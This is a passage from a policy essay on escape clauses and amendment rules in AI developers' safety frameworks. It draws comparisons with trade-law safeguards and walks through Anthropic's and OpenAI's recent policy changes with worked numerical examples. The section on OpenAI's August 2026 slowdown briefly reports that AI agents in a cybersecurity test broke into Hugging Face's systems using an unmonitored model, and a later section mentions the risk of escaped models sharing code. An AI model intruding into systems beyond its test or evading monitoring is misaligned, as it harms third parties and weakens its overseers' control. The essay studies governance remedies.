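| **Publication** | Findings and reasons, before a full measure | New text and list of differences, by the effective date | No deadline | Changes and justification, within 30 days afterwards |

### What the law requires

OpenAI's 30-day deadline matches the one in California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and comply with it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can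 seek a civil penalty for violations.

The 30-day period starts when the developer makes the change, so it gives no advance warning. A developer could weaken a standard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change the following month. It must give a reason, but the law doesn't set a test for whether that reason is good enough. The duty to comply applies to the framework as it currently stands, so a developer that amends a commitment before departing from it doesn't breach it.

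New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Both laws impose largely the same duties to publish a framework, follow it and justify material changes. New York's also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and this office could become a natural recipient for notices of suspension.

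The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must give the EU's AI Office access to their full framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office therefore learns of a change much sooner than Californians do, though still after the decision, and the public may see only a summary. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they are following their framework. OpenAI promises to make and carry out a plan to correct any failure it finds.

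Anthropic and OpenAI both give practical reasons for keeping their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and notes that laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. The definitions differ considerably. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

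Separation also keeps the most demanding promises out of the document the law enforces. OpenAI describes the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words in both frameworks, but only the voluntary one contains an instruction to halt development. This arrangement isn't necessarily bad, since companies would probably make fewer voluntary promises if all of them became legally binding. And a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary framework might still break California's law, which also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

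### Why a company would suspend when it can amend

The most serious objection to escape clauses in company policies is that a developer has little reason to use one if it can amend its commitment instead. Using the clause requires it to show that the trigger has occurred, explain itself in public, accept whatever burdens the clause imposes and eventually return to its commitment, while an amendment requires only a decision by its own leaders and a new document. Anthropic replaced its clause without ever having used it, which makes the objection hard to dismiss.

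The earlier worked example gives a sense of how large the difference can be. In that example, protection gains a party 3 in an ordinary period and 12 in a severe one, or 3.9 on average, and future periods count for 0.8 as much as the one before. Suppose that the clause costs 5 to use, but one party can rewrite its own obligations and nobody reacts. If it does so in an ordinary period, it gains 3 immediately and an average of 3.9 in every later period:

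3 + 0.8 × 3.9 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 18.6.

If the party keeps the commitment and uses the clause in severe periods, it gains 12 − 5 = 7 in one period out of ten, or 0.7 per period on average. From the next period on, that is worth 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8. Amendment is therefore worth 15.8 more, and the loss from a single burst of bad publicity would have to exceed that to deter the party from amending. In a severe period, the difference rises to 17.8.

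Under Article XXVIII of the GATT, a country that wants to change a tariff concession permanently must negotiate with the countries most affected. It can normally do this only at three-year intervals, and must give at least three months' notice. If the talks fail, it may go ahead, but the affected countries may withdraw equivalent concessions of their own. Suspending a concession under the escape clause is faster, and a provisional measure is faster still.

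Trade law therefore makes permanent change slower than temporary relief, which gives governments facing an emergency a reason to use the safeguard clause. AI companies, by contrast, have made permanent change the faster option.

### Anthropic's change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard for protecting model weights. The standard had previously covered theft by the company's own employees. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had or could request access to the systems that process model weights, which also made them the people best placed to steal the weights. Eight days after issuing the new version, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

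Anthropic could sensibly have decided that protection against employees determined to steal the weights belonged at the next safety level, because some employees have to work with the weights and such protection is difficult and expensive. But it made the change just before the standard first applied, so outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a badly drafted rule or removed a requirement it was going to miss.

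Anthropic could not have used its escape clause here, since the clause depended on a rival's conduct. A better clause would not have helped either, if it never let a developer's own delay justify a suspension. Under the old text, Anthropic would have had to meet the standard or postpone the activation and the release. Strict triggers are worth having, but they make amending the commitment more tempting, so a developer that adopts them also needs a strict rule for amendments.

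### OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI was not monitoring because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

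OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that a separate model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while other work continued.

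Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which required roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

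OpenAI ended the short pause on 28 August, when it restarted the large run. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally designated Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Its evidence included tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and an earlier model refused 59 percent. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after it had first raised the possibility of a Critical capability.

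Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one reads a single instruction. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out that the 2025 version did not specify any. If the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August counted as a specification, the duty to halt ended on the day it might have begun. If the framework called for a proper written standard, OpenAI continued some development when it should have stopped, without suspending or amending the commitment. OpenAI could also argue that the duty did not arise until it formally designated Astra as Critical in September, when the safeguards were already in place.

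The first and last readings are both defensible, which is a weakness of the framework. In it, OpenAI does not specify who decides that a Critical standard exists, or whether the company must publish that standard. So a company that can interpret a vague commitment in its own favour may need neither an escape clause nor an amendment. Still, OpenAI delayed valuable work at considerable expense and told the public about its suspicions before it had confirmed them, which is much better than waiting for proof.

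OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not manage to. On 18 August, it announced only that it would "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to reflect the capabilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what would happen to the halt at the Critical level or to its escape clause.

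Later statements give some idea of the direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers be required to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to put the practices into writing. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. However, Astra had already gone through development and release under the old text.

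### Making amendment slower than suspension

A notice period would be the simplest remedy. If Anthropic had promised to publish any weakening of its policy 60 days before it took effect, the old insider standard would still have applied when Claude Opus 4 came out. Employees, customers and outside experts would have had time to ask how many people the exclusion covered. A company could still ignore them, or plan ahead and publish its amendment earlier. But it would then have to reveal its intention before it could present the change as routine or the release as inevitable.

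A longer delay would do more. A developer could promise that a weaker standard will never apply to a model already in training when it announces the change. In the worked example, suppose an amendment takes effect one period after the announcement. Amending is then worth 0.8 × (3.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.2 = 12.8 more than keeping the clause, whether the current period is ordinary or severe. An emergency no longer strengthens the case for amending, so a party that needs immediate relief has to use the clause. But the gain from amending is still large, and a patient company would accept the delay to escape a commitment for good.

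That is the argument for requiring somebody else's consent. Exporting countries partly play this role in trade, but rival AI developers would be poor substitutes, since they might welcome weaker standards or block a reasonable change to hurt a competitor. Regulators would be more independent, but they may not want responsibility for approving voluntary promises. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already has to approve some Risk Reports. It would need only the power to refuse changes that weaken the policy. A board that knows it cannot easily weaken its commitments may promise less in the first place, but a workable escape clause would reduce that risk.

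Outside consent also requires outsiders to know what is happening. If a developer dismissed an employee over how they communicated with an outside evaluator, even for a good reason, colleagues might hesitate to talk to evaluators at all. A framework should therefore state in advance what staff may share with outside reviewers, and through whom.

None of these delays should apply to stricter rules. OpenAI was right to tighten its controls immediately in August 2026, and a 60-day wait would have made no sense. It can be hard to tell which changes weaken the rules, because a company can remove one safeguard, add another and call the result an improvement. Anthropic's version 3, which replaced promises to pause with new reports and goals, shows how hard such packages are to compare. It would be safer to judge each requirement separately and delay any reduction, whatever else the company adds.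 The company could still replace a useless or harmful safeguard at once if an outside reviewer agreed that the replacement was at least as protective.

A developer could still avoid the delay and the need for consent by first amending the rule on amendments, so both must apply to that rule as well. The developer could make the rule more credible by putting it in the framework it publishes under California's law. It would then have a legal duty to follow its own notice period, so weakening a standard overnight would violate the framework.

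## What suspension costs and how long it lasts

A developer that cannot quickly rewrite its commitments has to use its escape clause in an emergency and accept whatever burden the clause imposes. In trade, that burden is compensating the countries that lose exports. An AI company that lowers its safeguards has no trading partner to compensate, so the burden has to take some other form.

### What an importing country owes

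The compensation a government owes under the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* might be a lower tariff on another product the exporting countries sell. If the two sides have not agreed within 30 days, the exporters may retaliate by withdrawing "substantially equivalent" concessions. They must act within 90 days of the measure's start and give 30 days' written notice, and the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods can disapprove.

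Equivalence ties what the suspending country owes to the exporters' loss, as the theory of efficient breach recommends. But retaliation is a clumsy way to collect it. A lower tariff gives the exporting country something of value, whereas retaliation raises prices for its own consumers.

The 1994 agreement removed much of this penalty. Exporting countries cannot retaliate during a measure's first three years if it conforms to the agreement and responds to an absolute increase in imports. They can retaliate sooner if imports rose only relative to domestic production, for instance because domestic output fell.

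Bagwell and Staiger are wary of this change, since they find that an escape clause is worthless if using it carries no penalty. Beshkar (2010), in *Trade skirmishes safeguards*, is more favourable. Retaliation is wasteful, and an impartial body can reduce the need for it by announcing whether it thinks an emergency is real. In an earlier version, *Trade Skirmishes and Safeguards*, this body cannot enforce anything, but its opinion still helps because governments know too little about each other's circumstances. Bagwell and Staiger accept that better investigation might replace some of the penalty, but leave open whether it does so in practice. The answer matters to AI developers because they could more easily arrange an impartial reviewer than a partner who retaliates.

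### The American steel tariffs of 2002

On 5 March 2002, President George W. Bush approved safeguard tariffs on imported steel, which took effect on 20 March. They ranged from 8 to 30 percent and covered ten product categories, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). America's free-trade partners and most developing countries were exempt. In *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards*, Bush (2003) recalled that steel prices had been at 20-year lows, that the International Trade Commission had found serious injury from a surge in imports, and that the tariffs were meant to give the industry time to adjust. USTR told Congress that the tariffs would last three years, which is also how long the 1994 agreement can delay retaliation.

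The European Union prepared its response within weeks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties on imports* (2002) estimated that the tariffs affected at least €2.4 billion of European exports a year and would collect €626 million in duties on them. It proposed duties on American goods that would collect no more than that. US imports of some flat steel products had not risen in absolute terms, so the three-year bar did not protect that part of the measure. The Commission therefore proposed to collect €377 million of the total from 18 June 2002, through 100 percent duties on a short list of goods. The full list would apply from March 2005, or five days after a WTO ruling against the United States if that came sooner.

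The short list included rice, T-shirts, furniture and citrus fruit as well as steel. CMS Law-Now's *EU to introduce customs duty hikes of up to 100 percent* (2002) reported questions about whether the EU had chosen its targets for political effect. Citrus was a major industry in Florida, which had decided the 2000 presidential election. EU governments approved the plan in June 2002 but held back the short list while they sought a settlement, and never used it. Agence Europe's *Commission notifies WTO of suspension of tariff concessions on American products* explained that they had already authorised the larger duties, which would start after a ruling, without another vote.

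Eight WTO members challenged the tariffs. A panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and the Appellate Body largely upheld the result on 10 November. According to the WTO's summary of *US – Steel Safeguards*, American investigators had not adequately explained the link to unforeseen developments for each product. Imports of some products had been falling at the end of the period they studied. The investigators had also failed to show that imports from the countries subject to the tariffs met the conditions without counting imports from the exempt free-trade partners.

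The United States looked for a compromise that would preserve some protection, but the EU refused, according to ASIL's *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*. The European duties would have applied to about $2.2 billion of American exports from mid-December. PBS (2003) reported that Japan and South Korea were also considering retaliation. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, six days before WTO members adopted the ruling and more than 15 months ahead of schedule.

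He said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose and that economic circumstances had changed. The formal proclamation, published by The American Presidency Project, also cited changed circumstances. The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered a great deal, but the tariffs may also have become less valuable to keep. Scoop's *U.S. Disagrees With WTO On Steel Duties* (2003) recounts that the Trade Commission had concluded in September that the tariffs had limited effects, helping the steel industry and hurting the wider economy. A moderate penalty might therefore have been enough to end them. The EU's threat was also unusually credible because it specified the goods, the rates and the starting date, and would take effect without a further decision.

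### Twenty months without retaliation

The United States kept its illegal tariffs for more than 20 months, never faced the European duties and, like any government that loses a safeguard dispute, owed no refund. *The Remedy Gap* (Brewster, 2011) argues that this delay works as a second, unwritten escape clause. A government can break almost any trade rule, defend itself until it loses, and then comply. This route requires no injured industry and has no fixed time limit. In cases brought between 2005 and 2009, main proceedings that included an appeal took over two years on average, more than double the intended time. A dispute over American cotton subsidies took six and a half years to reach authorised retaliation.

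Brewster concludes that the United States could have kept its steel tariffs longer without retaliation if it had never called them a safeguard measure. Exporters may retaliate against an improper safeguard measure almost as soon as they win their case. In 2001, the EU imposed duties five days after WTO members adopted a ruling against an American safeguard measure on wheat gluten. For an ordinary violation, exporters must first allow a reasonable time for compliance, and may then face another panel, an appeal and arbitration over the amount of retaliation. A government that admits it is suspending a commitment can therefore face retaliation sooner than one that denies breaking any rule.

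Brewster doesn't think governments routinely exploit this. Many disputes involve sincere disagreement, and violations can damage a country's reputation. Wu (2015), in *Rethinking the Temporary Breach Puzzle in International Trade Law*, calls the loophole a "free pass" and asks why more countries don't take it. Governments do look for less demanding alternatives to the escape clause, however. Rosendorff and Milner note that anti-dumping duties can serve as one, because a government that accuses exporters of unfair trade doesn't have to compensate them.

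Suppose an AI developer has a 25 percent chance of getting caught if it quietly breaks a commitment, and would lose $800 million if caught. The expected cost of the breach is $200 million. If openly suspending the commitment costs more than that, a company that cares only about money will choose the quiet breach. Doubling the chance of getting caught raises the most that suspension can cost before this happens to $400 million. So a high price for using the escape clause depends on good detection of quiet breaches.

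### Time limits and the right to escape again

The steel tariffs would probably have ended even without a challenge, because the WTO limits such measures to four years, or eight with an extension (ten for developing countries). To extend a measure, the government must show that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting to competition. The extended measure cannot be stricter than it was at the end of the first period. If the government expects a measure to last more than a year, it must loosen it at regular intervals. If the measure lasts more than three years, the government must also review it by its midpoint.

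After a measure ends, the government must wait as long as the measure lasted, and at least two years, before restricting the same product again, so in the long run most governments can protect a product this way at most about half the time. As an exception for short emergencies, a government may restrict the product again for up to 180 days if at least a year has passed since it introduced the last measure and it has not restricted the product more than twice in the previous five years.

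Bagwell and Staiger offered a new explanation for the waiting period in 2005. A government that uses the clause now loses the right to use it next time, so claiming an emergency means giving up future flexibility. The government gains more from a higher tariff when pressure is severe, but it gives up the same amount of flexibility whatever pressure it faces today, because in the model today's pressure does not affect tomorrow's. Only a government under fairly high pressure will find the exchange worthwhile, which makes its claim believable to partners who cannot see the pressure.

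They proved that such a rule can leave both governments better off than a single fixed ceiling. The proof requires patient governments, a second ceiling only slightly above the first, and pressure that is equally likely to take any value within its range. The rule therefore works for a small relaxation, but may not be enough when a party wants to suspend a commitment entirely.

In the earlier worked example, protection gains a party 3 in an ordinary period and 12 in a severe one. If the only cost is a one-period wait, a party that uses the clause in an ordinary period gains 3 and gives up later opportunities worth only about 1.7, so it will use the clause whenever it can. If parties respect the wait, it has to last nine periods before ordinary use stops being worthwhile. But severe pressure then has a 61 percent chance of returning before the wait is over. If it does, the party would gain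 12 by breaking the agreement and at most 10.8 by staying in it, so it would leave.

A waiting period between suspensions also separates severe cases from mild ones less well when pressure lasts. A developer that faces a careless rival today will probably face the same rival in six months, so the more it needs the clause now, the more it loses by giving up later use. A waiting period is still useful in an AI clause as a limit on repeated use, alongside another deterrent.

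### A clause limited in size as well as time

The European Union's budget rules contain an escape clause with a limit that the AI clauses lack. The rules cap the growth of each government's spending. The national escape clause lets a country exceed its cap if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major effect on its public finances, provided that this does not endanger their medium-term sustainability. In March 2025, the European Commission invited member states to use the clause together to pay for defence.

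The clause let EU countries exceed their spending limits for four years, from 2025 to 2028, by at most 1.5 percent of GDP a year. The excess also could not be larger than the increase in a country's defence spending since 2021, so a government could not use the extra room to finance a tax cut. The Commission estimated that defence spending could rise by as much as €650 billion over the period. The Council of the EU activated the clause for 15 countries in July 2025 and for Germany that October, making 16 of the 27 members. France, Italy and Spain had not joined them.

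A country faces no penalty for using this clause, but it still has to borrow the money. That may explain why some heavily indebted countries stayed out, since lenders could charge them more. The clause deals less well with the return to ordinary limits, because a temporary clause can postpone a lasting conflict between two goals but can't resolve it. Countries are likely to need higher defence spending after 2028, and will then have to fit it within those limits or ask for more time.

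An AI clause could copy the limit on size. OpenAI's current clause sets only a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. A fixed limit would specify which safeguards the company may relax, and by how much. For example, it might let a company offer a model to more customers before finishing tests of a new misuse filter, but forbid it to weaken the protection of the model's weights.

### What an AI developer could pay

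The price AI developers pay for suspension should fall within the workable range and make concealment unattractive, and somebody must be able to collect it. The possible prices differ considerably on the last two points.

| Possible price | Does it deter a false claim? | Would it push an honest developer into hiding or leaving? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public admission of risk | Only if others react | Possibly, if it fears lawsuits | Yes, though a company can word it vaguely |
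| Pressing for regulation | Very little | Unlikely | Hardly, since effort is difficult to judge |
| Slower or narrower release | Yes, if it removes most of the gain | Yes, if it defeats the purpose of suspending | For public releases, but hardly for internal use |
| Money held in escrow | Yes, if the sum is large enough | Yes, if the sum is too large | Yes, because the company has already paid |
| Outside audit | Yes, if the auditor is independent | Less than most, if trade secrets stay protected | Yes, if the auditor has guaranteed access |
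| Executive pay | For managers, less for wealthy founders | Yes, if open use reduces their pay | Yes, if the board is independent |
| Legal penalties | Yes, if they are large enough | Yes, if they punish open use | Yes, but slowly |

A public admission takes almost no effort to write, so its deterrent effect depends on how others react. Customers might leave, or a government might intervene. If nothing happens the first time, the prospect of another admission will deter the company even less. In the grey zone, the admission should be a factual notice of which safeguard the company has relaxed and what it no longer knows. Lawyers would resist a demand that the company call its model dangerous, because victims could quote the statement in court.

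A duty to press for regulation is easy to perform badly. A company can hire lobbyists, publish proposals and hold meetings while quietly opposing the rules that would affect it most. It may even want regulation that burdens smaller competitors. The duty can have some value if the company has to endorse specific rules in public and disclose its lobbying. It should not be the only consequence of suspension, because a large company could fund it from its ordinary public affairs budget.

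Slower or narrower release reduces harm. A company might offer the model only to customers it has checked, or limit how many people can use it each week. The restriction can also remove the reason to falsely claim that suspension is justified, since a company gains little from releasing early to almost nobody. But an honest developer that suspends its commitment to keep up with a rival would gain just as little. And a company could keep using the model internally for research, where outsiders would see little and the commercial advantage might be larger.

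With escrow, a company pays money in advance to an independent trustee. The trustee could keep part of it when the company invokes the clause, keep more for each month the suspension lasts, and return the rest once the company restores its safeguards. Unlike a single payment, this would give the company a continuing reason to end the suspension. The sum should depend on the company's revenue or spending on computing power, because an amount that a large developer hardly notices could ruin a small one.

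The money should not go to competitors. In trade, the exporters who receive compensation have done nothing wrong, but an AI clause usually applies because a rival has been careless, and paying that rival would reward it for creating the emergency. The trustee could fund independent testing instead. A large deposit would still give the company a reason to deny that it had suspended a commitment, so someone other than the company would have to decide whether it had.

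An outside audit is the most promising condition to attach to suspension because it burdens a dishonest developer more than an honest one. Both have to spend staff time and share sensitive information, but only the dishonest developer has to worry that the auditor will find no emergency. This difference disappears if the developer selects the auditor and controls what it sees, so the framework should name the auditor, or a body that appoints one, before any emergency arises. If Beshkar is right about impartial opinions, a good audit would also allow the other conditions to be less demanding.

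Brewster finds that governments often prefer to leave the consequences of a violation to their successors. Company executives may have the same incentive, since a penalty that falls in four years may not trouble a chief executive who plans to leave in two. A board could address this by holding back bonuses until the company has restored its safeguards. But if executives decide whether to invoke the clause and lose money whenever they do, they have a personal reason to call the problem something else. It would be better to cut their pay only if they conceal a breach or restore the safeguards late. Even so, founders with billions of dollars in shares may not care about a bonus.

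A developer that invokes a valid clause in its published framework is still following that framework, so it should not be fined. Making a false statement about the emergency, or continuing a suspension past its deadline, should be a violation. California's frontier AI law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. Larger penalties would deter more abuse, but if they also applied to honest mistakes in judging a rival, companies would leave the clause out of their frameworks.

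A sensible clause would combine an audit, a factual public notice and a moderate deposit, and reserve severe penalties for deception and overstaying.

### Paying in safety work or in delay

Imposing a delay on a company that suspends a safeguard is a poor way to separate real emergencies from false ones, though it seems a natural penalty because the company hopes to gain time. Suppose that an earlier release is worth $10 million a week in ordinary times and $100 million a week when a rival threatens the company's position, and that suspending a safeguard saves ten weeks. If the clause imposes a four-week delay, the company still gains six weeks, worth $60 million in the ordinary case and $600 million in the severe one, so it uses the clause in both. If the delay is twelve weeks, the company would lose two weeks in either case, so it uses the clause in neither.

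Now suppose the company must do $300 million of additional safety work to suspend its commitment. In ordinary times, suspension would gain it only $100 million, so it keeps the commitment. In the severe case, suspension would gain it $1 billion, so it does the work and suspends. Safety work can separate the two cases because its cost does not rise with the value of an early release, while the cost of a delay rises in exact proportion to that value. Bagwell and Staiger's waiting period relies on the same principle.

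Paying for safety work can also benefit the public, which bears the added risk. If researchers use the money to test the relaxed safeguard or develop a better one, part of the payment goes toward reducing the harm from the suspension. Delay mostly makes the company lose value without passing it to anyone else, although it limits how long people are exposed to the model and gives outsiders time to examine the company's case for suspension.

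Anyone can see whether a company has waited, but extra work is harder to verify because a company can easily relabel work it had already planned. The clause should therefore require an increase over a published baseline, such as last year's spending on independent testing, and an auditor should check it. Computing power would be a useful unit because companies already measure it closely, as OpenAI did when it reported in August 2026 how much its expanded monitoring used. It is also scarce, so a company would notice having less of it. In a severe race, however, computing power becomes more valuable, and requiring a company to give it up starts to resemble requiring a delay.

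A short, fixed delay can still be worth including because it would give the auditor time to look at the evidence before the company lowered its safeguards. It should not be long enough to become the main deterrent to suspension.

### How the commitment comes back

An AI suspension should end automatically on a set date. Otherwise the company has to choose to restore an expensive safeguard, and it can always put that off. With automatic expiry, the company has to restore the safeguard or withdraw the model unless it can justify more time. Four years would be much too long, since developers replace their leading models within months. The first period should probably last a few months, with a fixed limit on the total length, including renewals.

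To renew a suspension, the company should have to show that the trigger still exists, using evidence gathered since the last decision, because the rival may have improved its safeguards, withdrawn its model or turned out to be less capable than it seemed. The company should also show what it has done to prepare to return to its commitment, as a government must show that its industry is adjusting. Three months without progress by the safety team is a reason to refuse renewal, unless a technical obstacle justifies the delay. Each renewal should restore some of the missing protection, so that the company doesn't have to restore it all at the end.

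The effects of suspending some commitments cannot be reversed. A company can reinstate a misuse filter on a model it runs on its own computers, and can stop offering the model to new customers. But if thieves copy the weights while security is weak, or the company publishes them, no later decision can undo it. An escape clause should therefore exclude safeguards whose failure could not be undone, or at least require much stronger evidence and a decision by an outside party before the company could relax them.

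The limit on reuse should apply to the safeguard and the type of risk across all of a developer's models. Trade law attaches the waiting period to a product, so a government cannot avoid it by issuing a new order on the same goods. AI developers release new models so often that a limit attached to each one would have little effect. A second emergency could still arise during the waiting period, so the clause might allow one brief suspension with an outside reviewer's consent, much as trade law allows short measures. If the same rival keeps creating the same emergency, the company should propose an amendment, with the notice and consent that a permanent change requires.

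## What happens when rivals' clauses trigger one another

A deposit, an audit and a deadline limit what a company gains by suspending its commitment, but a competitor can still cite that suspension as grounds for its own.

The companies' published policies can already trigger one another. Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous model, and OpenAI invokes its clause and reduces its safeguards in response. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. OpenAI's reduction could therefore help justify one at Google DeepMind. One of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If OpenAI had such a model and could no longer make that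 case, the promise would lapse without Anthropic invoking anything.

### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could fall. One is a race to the bottom, in which one developer drops a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. The others may gain little by following, because according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies in such a race all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same.

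The other path is slower, and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Each company makes a small reduction and reasonably concludes that it has added little risk, but nobody tracks the total. A sudden collapse would at least be visible, so a government might step in.

Slow erosion is hard to detect partly because companies measure risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most mature safety-critical industries compare the risk that remains after safeguards with a stable baseline. AI developers may instead compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. A company that compares each model with the last one can report a small increase every time. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk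 relative to competitors could let companies weaken their standards collectively.

There is some evidence that standards are slipping. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This is consistent with slow erosion, but a company can weaken a protocol for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

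### Why each follower adds risk

A company that follows a careless rival usually adds to the total risk. In the simplest case, which is accidents, suppose six developers have equal numbers of users and each causes one unit of harm a year. One relaxes its safeguards and its harm doubles, which raises the total from 6 to 7. The next company to follow raises the total from 7 to 8, an increase of 14 percent. If they all follow, the last one raises it from 11 to 12, an increase of only 9 percent. Each company adds the same amount of harm, but the percentage increase shrinks as the total grows. A clause that allows suspension when it wouldn't "meaningfully" increase overall risk may therefore become easier to satisfy as the situation gets worse.

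Opportunities for combined use grow faster than the number of models. Someone who wants to combine the strengths of two relaxed models has one possible pair when there are two models and fifteen when there are six. The chance of losing control rises from the earlier 1.99 percent with two models to about 5.9 percent with six. Williams and colleagues think that escaped models might also exchange code and strategies.

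### Three worked examples

Suppose that developers regard a 5 percent increase in total risk as too small to matter, and that each measures its increase against the level of risk at the time. After ten such increases,

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

so total risk has risen by 63 percent. Six developers would get there before any of them had used the clause more than twice. The calculation assumes that every increase lasts and that nobody reduces risk in the meantime.

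A chain can also start without a careless developer. If six developers each watch the other five, they make 30 separate judgements. Suppose each judgement has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly finding that the rival's safeguards are too weak. The chance of at least one wrong finding in a year is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

Over five years, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95 percent. These figures assume the mistakes are independent, but the same exaggerated announcement might mislead several companies. If all five observers of a company always made the same mistake, the yearly chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent, but each mistake would allow five companies to lower their safeguards at once.

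A false finding can also lead to a true one. If company A wrongly concludes that company B is careless and lowers its own safeguards in response, B can then correctly cite A's weaker safeguards as grounds for invoking its own escape clause.

The last example tests OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. Two companies start with safeguards at a level of 100 and take turns adjusting them. On its turn, each company underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 percent and sets its own 5 percent above that estimate.

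| Move | Company | Rival's actual level | Level the company believes | Level it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 90 | 94.5 |
| 2 | B | 94.5 | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| 3 | A | 89.3 | 80.4 | 84.4 |
| 4 | B | 84.4 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| 5 | A | 79.7 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| 6 | B | 75.4 | 67.8 | 71.2 |

Each move multiplies the level of safeguards by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so six moves reduce it from 100 to about 71. Each company believes throughout that it is the more careful one. The 5 percent margin is too small to offset the 10 percent error, and the companies would need a margin of about 11 percent to stop the decline.

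The example assumes that safeguards can be measured on a single scale, that both companies always err in the same direction and that they lower their safeguards as far as the clause allows. Errors in both directions would slow the decline but might not prevent it, because the clause lets a company lower its safeguards when it thinks its rival's are weak but doesn't require it to raise them when it thinks its rival's are strong.

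### What could stop a chain

The simplest safeguard is a fixed floor, a level of protection that no company may go below whatever its rivals do. With a floor of 85 in the last example, the decline would end at the third move. A floor limits both sudden collapse and slow erosion, and companies can apply it without assessing their competitors. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, is an example. But a floor can become inadequate as models improve, and Anthropic's board can amend its promise.

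Measuring risk against its level on a fixed past date also prevents small increases from compounding. If the limit in the first example were 5 percent above that level, the industry could add 5 percent in total, not 5 percent each time. The rule has to specify who may use this allowance, because if each of the six developers could add 5 percent of the starting level, the total could still rise by 30 percent.

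Anthropic still measures help with novel biological and chemical weapons against the models of 2023, but a fixed baseline for capabilities doesn't stop a company from lowering the safeguards it requires. As the baseline ages, it also becomes a poor guide to what one company can still prevent, since dangerous help may be freely available elsewhere. A company could sensibly publish both the increase since the fixed date and the effect of its latest decision.

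Companies could also agree not to cite another party's lawful suspension as grounds for their own. If A's first move in the table were a valid suspension, B would have to stay at 100 and the chain would end there. Trade law similarly often bars exporters from retaliating against a proper safeguard measure for three years. B would be at a disadvantage while A's suspension lasted, so the rule would be tolerable only if suspensions were short. It should also stop protecting A once A overstayed its deadline. The rule would not prevent a collapse that began with a careless outsider, because every company could cite the outsider directly.

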